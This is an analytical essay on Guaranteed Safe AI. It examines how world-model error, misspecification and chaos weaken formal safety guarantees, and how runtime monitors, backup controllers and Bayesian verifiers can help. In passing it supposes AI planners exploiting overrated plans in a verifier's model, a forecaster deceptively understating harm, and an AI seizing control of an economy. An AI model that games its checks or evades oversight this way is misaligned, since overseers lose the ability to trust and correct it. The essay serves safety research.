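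Researchers often state the lemma for an endless run in which a reward t steps away counts only γ^t as much, where γ is a number below 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective horizon, so again the error from wrong transitions grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that these bounds are looser than necessary. They allow a run that has already gone wrong to go wrong again, so they count some of the probability more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε)^t, the same expression as in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues. If the rewards are exactly right, this gives

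|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.001.

| Steps, which is also the largest possible total | Original bound on the error | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 |
| 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |

At 10,000 steps, the original bound is vacuous because it is no smaller than the largest possible total, which the error can't exceed anyway. Under the improved bound, the prediction could still be wrong by up to 90% of that total.

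No better bound is possible without more information, because a two-state system can reach it. Suppose the model predicts that a tank will stay safe forever, but the tank actually has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting each minute, and a burst tank never recovers. Over 1,000 minutes, the model predicts that every minute will be safe, while the true expected number of safe minutes is about 632. If the tank could overheat briefly and then cool down, the same ε would reduce that number by far less. Model error therefore weakens the guarantee most when harm is irreversible, and irreversible harm is a large part of what GS AI is meant to prevent.

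In practice, developers know the model's average error on their data, but not its largest error anywhere. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses average error. It adds a term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the one that collected the data, so the bound weakens as a plan departs from what people have tried before.

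### Planning for the worst model in a set

Instead of attaching an error rate to one model, a verifier can guard against a whole set of them, as the interval models did for the tank with the sticking relay. The general form of that method is the robust Markov decision process. It uses U(s, a), the set of next-state distributions that the modeller can't rule out when the AI takes action a in state s. The planner solves

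V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

The imaginary opponent again makes the choice that is worst for the AI, and the AI picks the action whose worst case is least bad. In the interval models, U contains every distribution that fits the intervals.

Suppose operators can run a dam in two ways. The best estimate of the daily chance of damage is 0.1% for method A, but the data can't rule out 2%. For method B, the best estimate is 0.5%, and the data rule out anything above 0.6%. An ordinary planner chooses A because it has the lower best estimate, while a robust planner chooses B because its worst plausible risk is lower. Robust planning steers the AI away from actions whose effects are poorly understood, which also makes the model harder to exploit. The drawback is that if the best estimates are right, B is five times as risky as A.

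A set of models can also avoid the steep decline of (1 − ε)^n. That formula applies when each step adds a new chance of error, but some uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as the maximum power of a heating element. If there is a 99.9% chance that U contains the true dynamics for the whole period, a proof that covers all of U supports a 99.9% guarantee, whether the period lasts a thousand steps or a million, and the chance of error per step doesn't need to be as low as one in a billion.

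It is hard to choose a U that contains the true model without making the bound meaningless. Dann and colleagues note that robust methods often need a known set from the start, which developers don't have when they learn the model from data. The opponent may also be unrealistically powerful. For example, the friction of a dam's gate may be unknown but constant, yet the usual method lets the opponent choose a different friction for every state of the reservoir.

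Dann and colleagues propose training the model against the policies most likely to exploit it:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

One player searches for the policy π whose value in the model M̂ differs most from its value in the real world M, and the other adjusts M̂ to reduce that difference. In experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered. That is useful for training, but small compared with the factor of a million between an ε of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

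### Is an honest guarantee strong enough to use?

Including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee answers the objection that a formal proof hides doubts about its model. A regulator can see that a 37% guarantee is far from certain, and can ask what evidence supports the ε behind a 99.9% one. But the figure reflects the model's reliability only if ε is right. If developers claim one error in a million steps when the real rate is one in a thousand, they will report a 99.9% guarantee for 1,000 steps when the correct figure is 37%.

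Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the problem has only moved therefore still applies. Someone has to justify ε or U, and both are claims about the world that a proof can't establish. Both also have to allow for the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong.

For the heated tank, physics and a wide safety margin can make that justification convincing. For an AI that advises a government on economic policy, even an ε of one in a thousand per day would be hard to justify, because people react to policies and the AI can search for plans that the model overrates. Over ten years, that ε would support a guarantee of less than 3%. A regulator who requires 99.9% would have to refuse permission unless the developers could justify a set of models for the whole period or shorten the time each proof has to cover. Refusing would be right on the evidence, but the guarantee would not have made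 the AI usable.

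## What if the real world is not among the models considered?

An error rate or a set of models is hard to justify if the modellers may have left out the true dynamics. Statisticians call this omission misspecification. Some of the most ambitious guarantees proposed for AI depend on the opposite assumption, called realizability, that the true dynamics are among the models considered.

### Learning which theory is right

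A Bayesian modeller starts with a list of theories and gives each one a prior probability. As data D arrive, the modeller multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gave to those data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The result, P(τ | D), is the posterior probability of theory τ. The modeller forecasts by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. A theory with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data, so the true theory can gain weight only if its prior is positive.

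Without realizability, more data can make the modeller more confident in a false theory. Suppose the tank's relay sticks at random in 10% of minutes, but the engineers consider only two theories, that it sticks in 5% of minutes or in 30%. The posterior moves towards the theory with the lower relative entropy, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the truth. The relative entropy is 0.021 for the 5% theory and 0.116 for the 30% theory. After 1,000 minutes, the data will typically favour the 5% theory by a factor of more than 10^30, so the engineers will be practically certain of a figure that is half the real risk.

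### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a verifier that uses the posterior more cautiously. The paper assumes that one unknown theory is correct. Most of the theories could disagree with it, but the highest risk that any theory predicts is always at least as high as the correct theory's figure. Since some theories are much less credible than others, the verifier considers only the plausible ones.

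It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. The verifier then blocks an action if any remaining theory puts the chance of harm above a chosen limit. The theorem states that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the remaining theories is never below the true risk, at any step or for any action.

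The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average because the data come from that theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, a trader could make money on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. The posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times the prior. If it doesn't fall that far, the true theory stays above the cut, because the combined posterior it is compared with can't exceed 1.

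Here is an invented example for the tank, with a limit of 1% on the chance of harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm from the next action |
|---|---|---|
| The relay is sound | 60% | 0.1% |
| The relay is worn | 38% | 0.5% |
| The relay is about to fail | 2% | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.65%, so a verifier using the average would approve the action. With α at 0.05, the cautious verifier would approve it too, because the third theory's 2% is too low for it to count. But if the three theories have equal priors and the engineers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. The third theory then counts, the bound is 20%, and the verifier blocks the action.

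The more theories the verifier considers, the more cautious it has to be. Suppose a theory's prior halves with each extra bit in its description. A true theory 1,000 bits long would start with a prior of about 10^−301, and α would have to be even smaller. Almost any theory that predicts harm would then block an action unless the data had decisively refuted it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version without α, for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted risk always predicts a risk at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and they call the assumption about the data unrealistic.

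Their experiment used a game with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features earned a reward, and a reward above a threshold ended the game in an explosion. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. The researchers played 10,000 games of up to 25 moves with each type of verifier.

With α near 0, the cautious verifier rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a verifier that used the weighted average. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below 0.00005. When α was large, the verifier usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

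The hidden list was always one of the 1,024 considered, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the true list is not among them. Bengio and colleagues include this problem among their open problems. They hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building the verifier's forecaster as a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail on other AIs. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that seeks to install a software patch. The forecaster would predict the consequences, and the agent could proceed only if the predictions met preset safety thresholds.

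Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the mathematics. The forecaster learns from data that separate facts from claims, so that "the earth is flat" enters only as something a certain person said. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its forecasts. The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous forecaster:

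P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When forecasters with similar training error are grouped together, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small, because a dangerous forecaster would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that.

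The paper still explicitly requires realizability, meaning that at least one correct causal model must be in the class. It supports this assumption by letting models be programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. The truth therefore plausibly has a positive prior, but that prior could be as tiny as in the 1,000-bit example, and limited data may never raise its probability much.

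The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal Bayesian would hold given the data, rather than the true ones. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't settle whether those probabilities reflect the real hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a reason to expect that a forecaster won't deceive people. But a forecaster whose training data lacks the relevant biology could satisfy every condition and still approve a dangerous molecule.

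### When the equations are slightly wrong

Chaos limits forecasts of a system's state, but a forecaster with the right equations can still give good probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a small error in the equations can ruin those probabilities. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect.

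Their example is a pond where a forecaster predicts the density of fish each week with the rule x → 4x(1 − x). The true rule is slightly different. If L is the value that the forecaster's rule gives for next week, their equation for the true value simplifies to

L − 0.02L(1 − L)

The forecaster's rule is therefore never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single week. The table shows the results of both rules, starting from a density of exactly 0.3.

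| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

Frigg and colleagues also ran ensembles of 1,024 slightly different starting values under each rule. In their main example, the two ensembles overlapped well after four weeks but barely overlapped after eight. The forecaster gave very low probabilities to the densities that occurred and high probabilities to others that did not. The researchers repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points, and the forecaster's eight-week probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

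Even the four-week probabilities were poor enough to cause large losses. The researchers simulated a casino that took bets on the density four weeks ahead, at odds set by the forecaster's probabilities. Nine gamblers each followed a fixed rule, such as always betting on outcomes with odds in a certain range, and knew nothing that the casino didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their starting money. In repeated runs from the 2,048 starting points, a casino with £1 million went bankrupt within 40 rounds every time. A planner that searches a world model for overrated plans would exploit such errors far more effectively than these gamblers did.

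The dispute is about how typical the pond example is. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its trajectories only slightly. The mathematician Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts diverge whenever a system is structurally unstable, and they call theirs a plausibility argument.

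Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than chaos does, but deny that it generally does. Chaos amplifies almost any small error in the starting state, but a lack of structural stability means only that some small changes to the equations would rearrange the trajectories. It doesn't follow that most changes would, or that the effect would be large or fast. They regard the pond as atypical and want modellers to judge each case separately. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms. *Climate modelling and structural stability* observes that writers often use the term "hawkmoth effect" loosely, which makes the disagreement harder to settle.

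The Lorenz system supports the case-by-case view. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that attractors of its type are not structurally stable. Yet Tucker's theorem about its long-run behaviour still holds when the coefficients change slightly, so structural instability doesn't make every useful prediction fragile.

The pond example also shows less than it first appears to. By the horizon formula, a measurement error of 0.005 would typically grow to 0.1 in about four weeks. The error in the equations took eight weeks to have that effect in the table, so it did not spoil the forecast unusually fast. The forecaster was misled because the ensemble varied only the starting value and treated the rule as exact.

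A sound model can allow for error in its own rule. Suppose the forecaster claims only that next week's value lies within 0.005 of 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, this narrows week 4 to between 0 and 0.075 and week 6 to between 0 and 0.811, and both ranges contain the true value. From week 7 onwards, the range is 0 to 1, which is still correct but rules nothing out. Frigg and colleagues write that "becoming uninformative and being misleading are very different vices". The difference is vital for a verifier, which blocks an action if the bound is uninformative but lets it through if the bound is misleading. But the forecaster has to know that a margin of 0.005 is enough, and can't calculate the margin needed without knowing the true rule.

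### Theories that leave something open

An AI is part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. This means it can't assume realizability, the condition that the real world is among the models it considers. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel for learners in this position. In their theory, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. "The next value is within 0.005 of 4x(1 − x)" is such a hypothesis, and it can be true even though nobody has written down the exact rule.

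As in robust planning, the AI picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to learn which of several sets to rely on. Applying Bayes' rule separately to each member of a set can lead an AI to abandon a plan that was best when judged from the start. To avoid this, the theory's update rule also tracks what the AI would have gained if events had gone differently.

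This approach can guarantee performance without a complete theory of the world. If the true world lies in one of the sets, and the sets meet certain conditions for learning, the AI eventually does about as well as that set's worst case allows. Some set still has to contain the truth, but this is a much weaker assumption than that one of the candidate theories is exactly right. The conditions for learning also matter for safety, because an AI can't learn from an irreversible mistake. And if the only set that contains the truth is very large, its worst case may be a catastrophe whatever the AI does.

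### Using past errors without a correct model

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works even if none of the candidate models is right. Suppose engineers have 99 past forecasts of the tank's temperature and the size of each error. They take the 95th smallest error, say 2 degrees, and predict that the next temperature will be within 2 degrees of the next forecast. If the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the prediction has at least a 95% chance of being correct. This holds even if the forecasts come from a terrible model, though a worse model gives a wider range.

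The assumption is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An AI breaks this assumption by choosing plans unlike those in the record. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so the range could miss the true temperature every time in a rare but dangerous situation. For a one-in-a-million chance of error, the engineers would need at least 999,999 past cases, because with fewer the range would have to include every possible temperature.

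*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to some data that are not exchangeable by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This works if the mix of situations has changed by a known amount but each situation still leads to the same outcomes. A thermostat moved to a colder building might meet that condition, but an economy that reacts to a new policy would not.

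Gibbs and Candès (*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, 2021) assume nothing about how the data arise. Their method widens the forecast range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. With a target of 5% misses and a typical step size of 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 forecasts will be within about one percentage point of the target, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

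That is a guarantee about the average rate of misses, not about how an unknown world will behave. The method can meet it because it receives the outcome after every forecast and, after enough misses, may give a range that includes every possible outcome. The guarantee doesn't cover when the misses happen, so a verifier could miss on exactly the promised 5% of its forecasts and one of those misses could be a disaster.

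### Good predictions from the wrong rules

A very accurate model may still not have learned how the world works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The network nearly always suggested a legal next turn, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible positions.

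The errors mattered when a journey differed from the usual pattern. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road were closed. With a 1% chance of this at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from about 99% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random walks through the city did much better, so the problem was partly due to the training data. Conformal prediction based on ordinary rides would not have revealed the problem, because rides with detours are not exchangeable with ordinary ones.

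In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that matched its outputs. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

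A model doesn't always need the correct laws to predict accurately. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before Newton, and a bound on a planet's position can be sound even if the network has not learned the law of gravity. But without the law, we have less reason to expect the predictions to hold when something new happens, such as a spacecraft pushing an asteroid off course.

The AI weather models that forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect have a similar weakness. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives a reason to expect such gaps. A model trained to predict observations may learn only correlations, such as that poor visibility goes with more collisions. But a safety engineer needs to know how a drop in visibility or a degraded sensor would affect a particular vehicle, which is a question about causes. Zou doesn't test any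 models, so the paper doesn't show how large this risk is.

### Can anyone bound the unknown without assumptions?

Dietterich objected that nobody can measure the gaps in a system's knowledge. He is right when observations are the only evidence. Suppose two worlds have produced exactly the same observations so far, but the AI's next action is harmless in one and certain to cause a disaster in the other. A verifier that has only the observations must give the same upper bound on the probability of disaster in both worlds, and for that bound to hold in both, it must be 1. Any bound below 1 requires a reason to rule out the second world or consider it unlikely, and the observations alone can't provide that reason.

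One response is to set aside a probability η for "none of our theories is right". If the theories support a bound of p on the chance of harm, and the verifier assumes the worst whenever they are all wrong, then

P(harm) ≤ p + η

This makes the doubt visible but doesn't say how large η should be. Bayes' rule can't update η in the usual way, because "none of our theories" assigns no particular probability to the data, so someone has to judge η from outside the model. A badly failed forecast is still a good reason to raise η, and a runtime monitor can look for such failures.

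The unavoidable assumption can be little more than the conservation of energy for the tank, but for a new molecule it is that biologists have already found every route to harm. A developer who claimed an η of one in a million for the molecule would be guessing.

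## Can short horizons, monitoring and backup controllers make up for an inaccurate model?

A developer who can't justify the claim that a model has a small chance of error over ten years may still be able to justify it for the next five seconds. Control engineers rely on this when they use feedback. The controller measures the system, acts, and measures again. Each measurement lets it correct the errors that have built up since the last one, so the model only needs to be accurate a short time ahead.

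### Steadying chaos with small nudges

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to stabilize chaotic motion with feedback, even though errors in chaotic systems grow very fast. Their method was much like one imagined by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had hoped that small pushes in the right places could turn unstable motion into stable motion. Five years earlier, the physicist Freeman Dyson had called that hope a mistake, arguing that a small disturbance to a chaotic system leads only to more chaos (quoted in Dubé and Després, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*).

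Their method relies on repeating paths, of which a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015). The system keeps passing close to these paths but never settles on one, because they are all unstable. The controller picks a path, waits until the system comes near it, and then slightly adjusts some setting at each step to keep the system there.

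The rule x → 4x(1 − x) has a path of this kind at 0.75, where the value repeats at every step. Suppose it describes the density of fish in a pond, as in the hawkmoth example, and a manager can slightly change the growth factor r, which is normally 4. If e is the distance of the density from 0.75, then for small e

next e ≈ −2e + 0.1875 × (r − 4)

Without a nudge, the error doubles each week and changes sign. Setting r to 4 + 10.67e makes the right-hand side zero. At a density of 0.76, the manager would set r to 4.107, and the next week's density would be 0.749 instead of 0.730.

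Suppose the manager's rule contains the same small error that spoiled the eight-week forecasts in the hawkmoth example. Without intervention, a pond density that starts at 0.76 swings further and further from 0.75 and reaches 0.34 in week 5. If the manager uses the wrong rule to make weekly nudges, the density settles at about 0.746. The rule is too inaccurate to forecast the density eight weeks ahead but accurate enough to control it. The predictability horizon only has to be longer than the time between corrections.

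Control can't begin until the state comes close enough to the target, as *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) notes when it applies the method to a similar rule. If the manager can change r by at most 0.1, the density has to be within about 0.009 of 0.75, and an uncontrolled pond is in that range only about 1.4% of the time. Noise can also cause occasional bursts that carry the system far from its target, according to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*. A safety guarantee would have to cover both the wait and the bursts. Feedback also works only on quantities that the operator can influence, so a dam operator can control the water level but not the rain.

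### The simplex architecture

A guarantee also has to cover a controller that makes bad choices. In the simplex architecture, engineers pair an unverified advanced controller with a simpler backup that they trust. Before each action by the advanced controller, the system checks whether the next state would be recoverable, meaning that the backup could still bring the system to safety from there. If not, the backup takes over. Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough, because a fast-moving machine may by then be unable to avoid an accident.

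*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Some engineers put most of the verification effort into the backup and the check, while others require no proof about the backup.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. They don't verify the backup in advance, but check each of its plans during operation:

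1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. A car could stop at the roadside, for example, and a drone could land.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check the whole plan against every disturbance in a stated set, such as all winds up to a certain strength.
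4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the cycle starts again.

If the system starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one, the stored plan always leads from the current state to lasting safety. This holds whatever the two controllers do, as long as real disturbances stay inside the stated set.

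Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks intended for encounters between two aircraft. When these networks steered three aircraft without the decision module, two came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the module set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, the closest any two came was 1,602 feet, and in a test with 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet. However, the module checked plans with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft, so these tests don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

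Nora Ammann recommends this design for GS AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the verifier then needs to check the advanced controller only over a short horizon of at least two time steps. But someone still has to show that the recovery would work, so the model has to stay accurate for as long as a recovery takes.

### A car on an uncertain road

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped truck and runs the check every half-second. The backup brakes as hard as the road allows. If μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the car's braking distance from speed v is

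d = v²/(2μg)

The engineers assume that μ is at least 0.5, so the car can stop within 400/(2 × 0.5 × 9.8), or 40.8 metres. When the truck is 60 metres away, another half-second at full speed would leave 50 metres, so the check allows it. At 50 metres, another half-second would leave only 40, which is less than the stopping distance, so the backup takes over. Each check covers that half-second plus about 4.1 seconds of braking, so the model has to hold for less than five seconds, however long the journey is.

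| Actual friction | Distance needed to stop | Result of braking at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.2 m | Stops 20.8 m before the truck |
| 0.5 | 40.8 m | Stops 9.2 m before the truck |
| 0.4 | 51.0 m | Hits the truck at about 10 km/h |
| 0.2 | 102.0 m | Hits the truck at about 51 km/h |

The last row could be an icy road. The check calculates correctly, but the car still crashes. The backup can't prevent this because its plan depends on the same assumption about friction. A sensor could detect that the car is slowing too little, but only after braking has begun, when it is too late to stop. Testing the brakes gently beforehand wouldn't show whether the road has enough grip either, because slowing by 1 metre per second squared shows only that μ is at least about 0.1. The engineers could assume a μ of 0.2 everywhere, but to keep the same braking distance the car could then never exceed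 about 45 km/h.

### Monitoring the assumptions

It would be better to check the assumption before relying on it. For example, the car could assume a μ of 0.5 only when the road is well above freezing, and slow down otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues include runtime monitors in their example of a self-driving car. These check whether conditions still match the world model's assumptions and, if not, switch to a backup controller before anything goes wrong. The backup has to meet a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions. A GS AI system needs a trustworthy backup because simply disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

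A monitor can also check for errors in the model itself. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The simulation approximates the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and nobody has proved a limit on the error this causes. A monitor could detect when the real ball strays from its simulated path and switch to a backup controller.

A safety guarantee depends on its world model, so monitoring is still useful once there is a proof, because a monitor can test that model. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under Ammann's post, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such a monitor from the verified model. The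 monitor checks whether the controller's decisions and the machine's behaviour fit the model, as the safety proof assumes.

Monitoring can also improve the figure in the guarantee. If the proof itself allows no failures, the union bound puts the chance of harm over n steps at no more than nε. If the monitor and backup also prevent harm in at least a fraction q of the model's errors, then

P(harm) ≤ nε(1 − q)

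With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, the bound without a monitor is 1, which guarantees nothing. A q of 99% would reduce it to 1%. But developers have to justify q as well as ε, and for the car on ice q is zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Each proof then covers a shorter period and can start from fresh measurements. Dickson objected that guarantees might be possible only over short periods. Ammann replies that even these would be useful, though a shorter period leaves less time to prepare the next proof. Risk still accumulates across renewals. If each day's guarantee allows up to a 0.1% chance of failure, the upper bound for a year of daily renewals is 36.5%.

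### How well do monitors detect failures?

Recent robotics research gives some idea of how large q might be, although it mostly measures failed tasks, such as a badly stacked block, rather than disasters. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that predicts failures from unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty in the robot's choice of actions. The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones. The table gives averages across the tasks, with alarm times as a share of the longest run allowed.

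| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Average time of alarm | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, strict threshold | 72% | 47% | 16% |
| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 30% | 35% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The last rule catches every failure almost immediately, but only because it stops nearly every run. For the strict threshold, Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms under familiar conditions. A safety guarantee would need a limit on missed failures, which they can't prove because they calibrate the monitor only on successful runs.

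*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's progress from the internal activity of its neural network and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. In simulation, with false alarms at 5%, the monitor had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. On a real robot, it detected spilled coffee beans poorly, perhaps because a spill changes little of the camera image.

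*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports much better results in one set of tests, where its monitor caught 99% of failures, typically 10 time steps after they began, with 3% false alarms. On a physical robot, the false alarm rate was 13%, and there were too few attempts to measure the monitor's accuracy precisely. Adding more detectors may not help, since *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) cautions that combining them can increase false alarms and that its own two categories of failure may not cover every kind.

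Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor catches 64% of failures. In 10,000 runs, it would catch about six of the ten failures and raise about 500 false alarms. Operators might start to ignore the alarms. Catching a failure also counts towards q only if the backup still has time to prevent the harm.

### Harm that no backup can undo

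A monitor can block a bad command before it reaches the machinery, but it can detect that the physical system is departing from the model only after the departure has begun. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a fallback can recover from a violation if the actions that caused it had no permanent physical effect, for example because the system can still discard them.

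If an AI releases a harmful engineered organism that spreads, no backup can recall it, so q is zero and the guarantee depends entirely on the model. Time-limited deployment doesn't help either. An AI allowed to operate for one day could release the organism that day, and the organism could keep spreading after the AI was shut down.

The table compares a power grid, which Ammann considers a good fit for GS AI, with a social system, an economy where an AI sets the rules for bank lending.

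| Difficulty | Power grid | Lending rules |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | A fault can destroy equipment, but operators can usually restore the supply | Families who lose their homes may never get them back |
| Delayed harm | An imbalance between supply and demand shows up within seconds | Bad loans may take years to default |
| No safe fallback | Operators can disconnect some customers to protect the rest | A sudden halt to lending could bankrupt sound businesses |
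| Deviations that no sensor records | Meters measure the main flows, though a faulty or hacked meter can mislead | Fear, loss of trust and informal debts may not appear in the data |

A delay also lets the AI repeat its mistake. If bad loans take two years to default, banks could make two years' worth of them before the monitor had anything to detect, even if it checked the data every day. And if the AI searches widely for rules that pass its checks, it may find ones whose harm never appears in the data.

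The grid has these problems too, since a blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment. But its operators can often correct an imbalance within seconds or minutes, so the model has to be accurate only for about that long. A recovery from bad lending rules could take years, and the verifier would need a model of how borrowers and banks will behave throughout, so feedback would not remove the need for long-range prediction.

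## If an AI can carry out a catastrophic plan, must an accurate world model be possible?

A verifier for an AI's lending rules would have to predict borrowers and banks for years ahead, which may look hopeless. But an AI that could seize control of an economy would seem to need the same ability. This is the idea behind the second reply by Dalrymple and colleagues. Spelled out in full, it has four steps:

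1. The AI that people fear most can make complicated plans and carry them out with high reliability.
2. No AI could do that without an accurate model of the parts of the world that its plans involve.
3. So if such an AI is possible, an accurate model of those parts is possible.
4. A verifier could use such a model to check the AI's outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues state the first step and then conclude directly that sufficiently accurate models are possible, so steps 2 and 4 are a reconstruction. The argument is a dilemma for critics. If nothing can model a society accurately, no AI can reliably carry out a plan that depends on how a society will react, and there is less to guard against. If an AI can reliably carry out such a plan, the critics are wrong about how accurate models can be.

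### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The best support for step 2 is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is an approximate table of these probabilities.

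The agent's goals consist of sub-goals in a set order, such as reaching a workshop and then repairing a machine. A goal can also offer a choice between two or more such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could achieve.

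Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices are then enough to reconstruct the whole table. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

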